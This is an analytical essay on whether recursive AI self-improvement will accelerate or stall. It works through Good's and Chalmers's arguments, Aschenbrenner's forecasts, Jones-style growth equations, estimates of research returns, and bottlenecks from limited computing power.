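# Will AI progress keep accelerating or hit a bottleneck? Two responses to the intelligence-explosion argument

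## The intelligence-explosion argument and the two usual responses

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by recursive self-improvement. In this feedback loop, AI contributes to building more capable AI, with or without human help, and the more capable AI can then contribute more. If the loop ran for long enough, it would lead to superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than the best humans, or large organisations of them, at nearly all intellectual work.

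AI has already helped to improve AI in small ways. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, found better ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks run on. This sped up the training of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. The Hindustan Times reported the case in *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), adding that no AI model could yet build its own successor.

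People new to the intelligence-explosion argument tend to respond in one of two ways. Some say that growth compounds, so superintelligence will arrive very quickly once AI does the research. Others say that nothing grows forever, so progress must eventually hit a limit. Both responses are partly right, but neither is enough to predict what will happen in a given year.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In an earlier version, Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of a baby Newton. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical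 one.

I. J. Good's 1965 version defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* repeats this forecast and includes the proviso about docility, which most later quotations drop.

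In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's short, dense passage into separate premises, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

For the loop to start, someone has to build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Good's definition requires a machine that is better at everything, which is far more than the loop needs. Chalmers points out that any ability that amplifies itself would be enough. Programming might be one, provided that the other abilities people care about improve with it. Most recent versions of the argument require only AI that can do AI research.

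The argument next infers that a better thinker will be a better designer. This assumes that thinking is what limits design. If a new AI system also requires scarce chips and months of computing time, a cleverer designer still has to wait for them like everybody else. Chalmers classes shortages of this kind as "situational defeaters", circumstances that keep a system from using an ability it has.

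The step also has to repeat. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could easily fail. Suppose that one generation improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on. Every system builds a better successor, but the series never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Chalmers still finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed the computer, while the average person has designed nothing of importance. But differences between people are weak evidence that the thesis would hold over many generations of machines.

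Finally, it all has to happen quickly. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but he gave no rate. To get one, Chalmers has to add the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even then, he cautiously defines "soon" as within decades. So if every step of Good's argument holds, it shows that machine intelligence would keep increasing, but not how fast.

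### Terms for growth

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage in each period, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rises and the doubling time shrinks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after.

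Singular growth is an extreme form of super-exponential growth, in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers quotes a 1996 illustration by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two years after AI systems match humans, their speed doubles. Since the faster systems now do the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. These intervals add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model must stop describing the world accurately by that date.

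An S-curve looks exponential at first, then flattens towards a ceiling. Most things that grow exponentially for a while turn out to be following an S-curve.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five orders of magnitude make a factor of 100,000. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. If a company gets ten times as much computing power, and its researchers find algorithms that need only a tenth as much computing for the same result, its effective compute rises a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Better algorithms can therefore raise effective compute without any new chips.

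### "Growth compounds"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a fast explosion in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He expected automated research to increase effective compute by five or more orders of magnitude within a year. He estimated that this was about the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI models released four years apart.

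Better algorithms were adding about half an order of magnitude a year, through the work of a few hundred researchers at each leading laboratory. Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, on the rough assumption that a person thinks at 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute. He rounded this to a million times more research effort, which he assumed would speed up this progress only tenfold, to five orders of magnitude a year.

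Nor did he ignore the obvious objections. A bottleneck is anything that slows or stops AI progress even when more or better AI research labour is available, and Aschenbrenner went through five of them:

- Computing power for experiments would stay limited. He thought this the most important of the five, and answered that automated researchers would waste far less of it on bugs and badly chosen experiments.
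- The last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate. He expected that to cost a couple of years.
- Algorithms might be close to the best possible. He doubted it, given how crude the current ones are.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the extra researchers might only keep progress at its old pace. He replied that it would be a strange coincidence if a million-fold increase were exactly enough to stand still.
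- For the same reason, a burst of progress might soon fizzle. He read the evidence as favouring continued acceleration, and added that so large a one-off boost would carry progress several orders of magnitude even if the loop could not sustain itself.

None of these, he concluded, seemed "sufficient to definitively slow things down".

The weak point is the factor of ten, which Aschenbrenner did not measure. He found it "hard to imagine" that automated researchers could not use computing power ten times better, and some laboratory colleagues agreed that fewer mistakes alone would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. The predicted progress is proportional to this factor. With a factor of three, the year of explosion would yield one and a half orders of magnitude instead of five, which is still three years of progress in one.

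In Aschenbrenner's more cautious timetable, AI speeds up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by more than three times in 2027–28, and by ten times or more in 2028–29. Only the first stage can be compared with events so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data from August to October 2026 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is close to Aschenbrenner's forecast, although METR looked at test scores rather than the speed of research.

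Some people still hold this response confidently. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation from METR's figures puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck in the way, though he allowed that one might turn up. METR was more guarded about the same evidence. Infobae reported that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions, so outsiders cannot easily check the finding.

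### "Nothing grows forever"

As a slogan, this is hard to dispute but not very informative. A better version starts from how growth looks while it is still going on. Chalmers, who takes the explosion seriously, concedes that most feedback loops in nature slow down for lack of energy or some other resource. Ord adds that the early part of an S-curve can follow an exponential very closely. We would therefore see a long run of steady doublings whether or not a plateau lay ahead, so the doublings alone can't settle whether one is coming.

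The plateau could also come well before the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several places where progress might stall. The best possible silicon chip may fall far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far below the best possible algorithm. The data that AI systems learn from also lack a lot of information about many fields, especially knowledge that nobody writes down.

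Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2026) have applied this way of thinking to measurements. Their paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, challenges METR's finding that the length of task AI systems can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They fitted an S-curve to METR's own data and found that its inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, had already passed. Their second model, which separates a system's base capabilities from its reasoning capabilities and lets each improve at its own rate, puts an inflection point in the near future. The paper dates from February 2026, before the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November. People also disagree about how much one can learn from a fitted S-curve about when a trend will flatten.

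### One doubling or twenty

The claim that a trend must end is true whether the trend stops after one more doubling or after twenty. One more doubling would leave AI at twice today's level on whatever measure is doubling, and twenty would leave it at about a million times today's level.

Aschenbrenner forecasts five orders of magnitude, which is between sixteen and seventeen doublings. Someone who is certain that growth will end, but puts the end at twenty doublings, has already accepted his entire forecast. Aschenbrenner also agrees that growth will end. He considers 25 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress impossible, because people could then train a GPT-4-level system with fewer than about ten arithmetic operations.

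The response "it compounds" is also incomplete, because it gives a doubling time but not the number of doublings. At half an order of magnitude a year, efficiency doubles roughly every seven months. That rate multiplies efficiency by about 30 in three years and by 100,000 in ten, so the total gain depends on when the growth stops.

So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hardly anyone in this literature denies the feedback or thinks it can continue forever. The remaining disagreement is about where the limits are and how much they constrain progress, so the limits have to be discussed one at a time.

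### Sandberg's list

After a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg was struck by how confident some people there had been about the speed. He asked an email list what key factor limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and offered seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) answered all seven and added an objection of their own, that human-level intelligence might require quantum computing. They assumed an AI able to understand and improve its own design, and asked what could stop it from there.

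Loosemore and Goertzel's most interesting reply concerns experiments. Some experiments depend on slow natural processes, and adding scientists does not make a crystal grow faster. But in 2011 laboratories complained that researchers were scarce and expensive, not that natural processes were slow. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that it would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time, and that more minds would find faster ways to experiment. This is a fair argument that there is some room to speed up experiments, but it does not show that they could run a thousand times faster. The complaints have also changed since 2011. The Hindustan Times article names access to computing power, which AI researchers need for their experiments, as the most important physical constraint on self-improving AI.

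They answered the software-complexity objection by saying that an AI that found its own code too hard to improve could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. This shifts the problem to hardware, another item on the list. They granted that an AI needing a world-class supercomputer would be hard to copy, since even a massive effort might build only hundreds of such machines, and they expected this to dampen the early stages until costs fell. They also argued that signals in the brain travel so slowly that a switch to electronics could bring a thousandfold gain before light-speed delays mattered.

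Loosemore and Goertzel concluded that there was no good reason to expect an intelligence explosion to fail. They defined an explosion as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human level but declined to specify how long it would take. Even a century-long climb would qualify as "an explosion of sorts". Sandberg had asked how fast an explosion would be, but they mostly addressed whether one would happen. They also considered each possible obstacle separately, although several obstacles that each look unlikely can still add up to a good chance that at least one of them will limit progress.

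### Ceilings, brakes and delays

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "bottleneck" for three kinds of obstacle. A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass, a brake slows progress, and a delay is a fixed wait before progress resumes. Aschenbrenner's list contains all three. A limit on how good algorithms can get is a ceiling, scarce computing power is a brake, and the hard last tenth of the researcher's job is, on his account, a delay.

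A numerical example shows the difference. Suppose automated research would otherwise run at his rate of five orders of magnitude a year. With a brake that halves the rate, the five orders take two years. With a two-year delay, they take three. With a hard ceiling at three orders of magnitude, progress never reaches five, but for about the first seven months it looks exactly the same as it would with no limit.

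Some obstacles can fall into more than one category. A wait of several months for a training run is a delay if it happens once. If every new generation of AI needs such a run, the wait sets a minimum time for each round of improvement and acts as a brake. Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. It could slow super-exponential growth to an ordinary exponential, possibly a very steep one, well before growth reached any ceiling.

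Progress can therefore run into a severe bottleneck and still be fast. Aschenbrenner's forecast is an example. He expected a million times the research effort to increase the pace only tenfold, which is 100,000 times less than if pace rose in proportion to effort. That would still fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. Ord makes a similar point about a tenfold speed-up that leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. Growth wouldn't become super-exponential, but each calendar year would still bring ten years of progress at the human-only rate.

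## When self-improvement outruns diminishing returns

Whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis holds depends on how much design ability each generation of AI gains over the last. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI system can do after using its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster hardware.

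Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, though he warned readers not to treat the comparison as an argument. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain per round, and the same is true of AI.

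He then described three possible outcomes, for k well below 1, just above 1 and far above 1. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing, so millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI joins a world economy that has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially, and gradually speeds up that growth. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI system improves its own algorithms without having to wait for new chip factories. As evidence for the explosion, Yudkowsky cited human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. In a footnote, he called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

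None of these sketches included measurements. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that historical data could prove it wrong. Several researchers have since tried this, using an equation economists developed for technological progress in general.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. Ord's Forethought paper writes it as

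dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's work, A is the level of technology in a whole economy. For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much work of a given quality a given amount of computing power can do. The left-hand side is how fast A increases, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much useful research. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers do only about 1.4 times as much, because they repeat one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

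The exponent β represents how much harder ideas get to find as A grows, an effect called "fishing out". If β were zero, a team of fixed size would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, a team that used to add 10% a year adds only about 7% once A has doubled. With a fixed number of researchers, any positive β makes growth slower than exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of real technology by population growth, since better technology supported more people, who produced more ideas.

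Now put AI in place of the human researchers. The amount of research labour is then the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run, which is computing power C multiplied by efficiency A. Replacing L with C·A gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Suppose C stays fixed, so all the improvement comes from software. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

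The returns parameter r, equal to λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates under full automation. Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, because when human research effort grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort. For example, if effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2, and steady progress requires one doubling of effort for every two doublings of efficiency. Under full automation, AI labour doubles every time efficiency does, which is twice as often as steady progress requires, so progress speeds up.

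Notation differs between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His r passes 1 at the same point as the returns parameter, but the two usually differ elsewhere. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the returns parameter is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the returns parameter is still 2, but Ord's exponent is 1.25.

The returns parameter r therefore determines whether progress accelerates, but not how strongly. For a given r, more duplicated effort brings growth closer to a plain exponential. Aschenbrenner assumed that a million times the research effort would speed up progress tenfold. If duplicated effort were the only reason the speedup was so much smaller than the increase in effort, λ would be about one sixth. With r at 2, each doubling would then take 94% as long as the one before, compared with 71% if λ were 1.

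### Ten doublings

Suppose AI has taken over AI research, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes as long as the one before it, divided by 2^(λ−β). The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting value.

| λ−β | r, if λ is 1 | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time for ten doublings |
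|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.37 | 2 | 5.8 | 68 | 3.3 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 75 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If λ−β is 0.5, the first three doublings take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, and the tenth takes about 16 days. If λ−β is −0.5, the first three take 12, 17 and 24 months, and the tenth takes more than 22 years.

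During the first year, it would be almost impossible to tell which of these cases we were in. Six months in, the fastest-accelerating case is slightly behind because more of its gain comes late in the year, and the highest figure is only 6% above the lowest. Nobody can measure software efficiency that precisely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months.

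In the accelerating case, all the remaining doublings, however many, fit into the first 3.4 years. This is called singular growth. Ord points out that growth can accelerate without being singular. If the speed of progress were proportional to A·log(A) instead of a power of A, growth would accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any finite date. He thinks this could happen if AI researchers became slightly more productive as their numbers grew, say because they learned from one another. Measuring returns over a limited period can't establish which form the growth takes in the long run.

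In Jones's equation, harder ideas slow growth but don't cap efficiency. In the slowing case, where λ−β is −0.5, efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the square of time, so it passes any level given enough time. Yudkowsky's fizzle was harsher because the gains from reinvestment converged to a limit.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagined that software was doubling every month when full automation arrived. With r at 0.7 and no duplicated effort, the four doublings after the first take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They thought the capacity of leading AI systems was already growing at roughly this pace, counting better hardware and larger budgets. With r at 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.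 Over the first few months, the starting pace matters about as much as r.

Growth is exactly exponential only if λ equals β, which would normally be a strange coincidence. Eth and Davidson suggest that growth could still hover around this threshold if people restrict AI research whenever progress feels too fast and lift the restrictions whenever it feels too slow. They compare this with the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed lockdowns as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell, which kept the virus's reproduction number close to 1 in many countries.

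### Harder ideas and more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks one of the main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion is that new ideas get harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and after a while each catch takes days instead of minutes.

He has good evidence that research works this way. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971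 and 2014.

Thorstad expects the same of AI, whoever does the research, because fishing out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He makes an exception for the part of the decline that comes from the difficulty of mastering an ever larger stock of knowledge, since AI is good at that. But he argues that even a small decline, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would become very large and lower the growth rate.

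The decline in research productivity compounds, but so does the growth of the research workforce. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5 again, after ten doublings a given percentage improvement takes 32 times as much research effort as it did at the start. That is a larger fall in research productivity than the chip industry's over four decades. But the number of AI researchers has risen 1,024-fold, so progress is 32 times as fast as when it began.

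Eth and Davidson make the same point with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs three papers, they finish it in a month and a half. If it needs six, they take three months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it needs more.

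Moore's law, which Thorstad uses as evidence of declining productivity, also has very high returns by this standard. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. This gives an r of roughly 5. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier report by Davidson that puts r at about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. Those figures may be too high, because experience on the production line and economies of scale also made chips cheaper. Still, the chip industry was probably well above the threshold. It never exploded because human engineers did the research, and better chips did not increase the number of engineers in anything like the same proportion.

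Thorstad's premise is right, but his conclusion does not follow unless he also compares the difficulty of finding ideas with the growth of research labour. His argument is stronger over a long run of improvement, because β should rise as the easier ideas are used up. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, since any given amount of hardware has some best possible software. The disagreement is therefore about how far AI can improve before r drops below 1, and data on drugs and crops provide little evidence about that.

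Thorstad draws another warning from world population. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of population had increased roughly in proportion to population itself. A famous 1960 model of this kind of growth predicted an infinite population in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

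Falling birth rates explain this failure better than fishing out does. Prosperous families began having fewer children, so additional output no longer led to additional people. The same thing could happen to AI. Under the equation's assumptions, companies keep turning better software into more research labour, but they might stop, for instance if they could make more money by selling the extra capacity to customers.

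### What counts as a doubling

Doubling A in the equation means running twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and notes that it isn't strictly an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter if that were more productive.

More copies of an AI are not always worth much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. They are unsure whether properly accounting for intelligence would raise or lower estimates of r. A smarter researcher might be worth a great many ordinary ones, which would increase r. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would reduce it.

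Eth and Davidson deal with this by counting an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes research labour proportional to A by definition, so the equation can cover smarter systems too. But nobody has historical data in those units. We have data on how much computing it takes to reach a fixed score on some test, and we have to guess how to convert that into those units.

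The choice of units can also change the apparent shape of growth, as Ord shows with chess. A gap of 400 points in Elo rating means odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 40 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, by 26% a year. Ord says some papers have contrasted the linear progress of chess programs with faster growth elsewhere, when the difference may only be that Elo ratings are logarithmic.

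This problem is even worse for general intelligence, because it has no agreed scale. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, in which going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence counts as the same improvement as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, in which it counts as the same improvement as going from 2 to 3. Both depend on what one unit of intelligence is, and until someone defines that, nobody can check the claim that AI progress is exponential.

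The date a particular AI system appears does not depend on how anyone scores it. Ord also proves that if growth reaches infinity at a finite date on one measure, it does so on every other measure that rises without limit as the first one does. The logarithm of a measure, for example, grows much more slowly than the measure itself, but it still reaches infinity on the same date.

Some measures don't rise together in this way. Engineers often record a machine's mean time between failures. If the machine stops failing, this number becomes infinite, while the share of tasks it gets right reaches 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

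The threshold at r = 1 does depend on the scale, because it assumes that A counts research labour. If someone measured the square of A by mistake, every doubling of labour would look like two doublings of software. Their r would be twice the true value, so a true r of 0.7 would appear to be 1.4.

This matters in practice because most of the data measure how efficiently AI systems are trained, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run. Eth and Davidson explain that if researchers shrink a language model without making it worse, its training cost falls by roughly the square of the factor by which its running cost falls, since a smaller model also needs less training data. In image recognition, however, OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15, which is nearly the same rate. Halving the estimates to account for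 this difference would therefore probably be too harsh, although OpenAI's comparison covers only one field, mostly before 2018.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson based their main estimate on Epoch's analysis of image recognition between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured output by the computing needed to train a system to a given standard, which halved about every nine months. It measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers involving both computer vision and deep learning, the neural-network method behind most current AI. The median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

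They then looked at other kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a class of logic puzzles) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these. The chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming didn't use deep learning, and the figure for reinforcement learning is about the amount of data needed, not computing. Eth and Davidson got the figure for algorithms in general by dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by the 7% annual growth in American programmers and computer science degrees, and they tell readers not to trust it much. For language models, they had only preliminary work at Epoch, which pointed to an r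 at least as high as in image recognition.

Eth and Davidson adjusted their estimate of r upward twice. The data on training leave out techniques that make a model run faster and improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning or better tools. They thought including these might increase r by up to a factor of two. The data also miss most new capabilities, as opposed to old capabilities at lower cost, and they thought it plausible that including those would raise r by another factor of two. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, "with high uncertainty".

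This evidence falls far short of I. J. Good's view that the explosion was unquestionable. Without the adjustments, which are informed guesses, the image-recognition data leave a substantial chance that r is below 1. The first adjustment is based partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after training had the same effect as tripling computing power each year, about the same as improvements to training itself. But counting this extra progress increases r by the full amount only if the count of researchers already includes the people who produced it, since otherwise the calculation adds their output without their effort.

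Ho and Whitfill estimated r again in two ways. They first used the number of published papers to measure effort. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models. But the ranges were very wide, and the evidence as a whole did not show whether r was above or below 1.

Their other method used figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train. Ho and Whitfill gave computing roughly two thirds of the weight in research effort, because they guessed that it took about that share of the research money. Together these numbers give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. Uncertainty about software progress alone could put r on either side. It would be about 1.4 if efficiency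 doubled every 5 months, the fast end of Epoch's range for language models, and about 0.5 if efficiency doubled every 14 months.

Both methods leave out some of the research effort. Language models depend on residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language excludes that work. Similarly, a count of OpenAI's staff omits the academics whose ideas the company used. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, in which case including it would increase r. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have made it improve faster.

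The published estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, draws heavily on estimates Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, and so do Eth and Davidson. Ho and Whitfill's count of papers also follows an earlier method. If counting papers or authors is a poor way to measure research effort, many of these estimates are wrong for the same reason.

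Ho and Whitfill also have doubts about the equation. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and the level of technology grow by a few percent a year. An explosion would increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years, which is far outside the range of the data. The equation also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, although in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden burst of research can achieve. This version is more realistic, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

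On this evidence, r could easily be somewhat above or below 1 at present, so the data don't support a confident forecast of either acceleration or slowdown. A more serious problem is that all the estimates come from years when researchers' computing power was growing, whereas the software-only explosion holds it fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one standard way of allowing for this would divide r by three and put all their estimates below 1. The same division would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into 0.3 to 1.3. The size of the correction depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from the records of four AI companies.

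## Whether research can speed up without more computing power

Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a change to a neural network improves it, and training takes chips. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a few hundred people use now, most might spend their time waiting. Experiments already take up most of the supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly shape a released model.

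In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, Tom Davidson calls limited computing power the best objection to a software-only explosion and tries to answer it. Automated researchers would surely waste less computing power than people do. But once they had removed the waste, each new idea would still take more experiments than the last. They couldn't run more experiments with the same chips, so progress would slow down again. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments.

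### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ% more chips per researcher. When σ is close to 0, extra researchers are nearly useless without extra computing power, just as extra bus drivers are useless without extra buses. When σ is very large, the two inputs are almost interchangeable. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ).

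Suppose the weights are equal, K stays at 1 and L starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, output is 2/(1 + 1/L). As L grows, 1/L approaches zero, so output approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If σ is 1, output is the square root of L, which grows without limit as L increases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
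| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no cap |

Whether σ is 0.83 or 1 hardly matters with ten times the labour, but it makes a fortyfold difference with a million times the labour. Aschenbrenner's guess that a millionfold increase in effort would speed up progress tenfold corresponds to a σ of about 0.77, if the shortage of chips is the only constraint on the researchers.

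The caps also depend on γ. If computing has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, and σ is 0.83, the cap falls from 32 to less than 8. With the same weight and a σ of 1, each doubling of labour counts as a third of a doubling of effort, which is why their correction divided the returns parameter r by three.

These caps limit the speed of research, not how good AI can eventually get, but they can still end an explosion. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, unlimited labour might make research 32 times as fast. Because ideas get harder to find, the growth rate then halves each time software becomes four times as efficient. After ten doublings in efficiency, software is a thousand times as efficient, but progress has slowed to its pace before automation. With a cap of 2, progress returns to that pace after two doublings.

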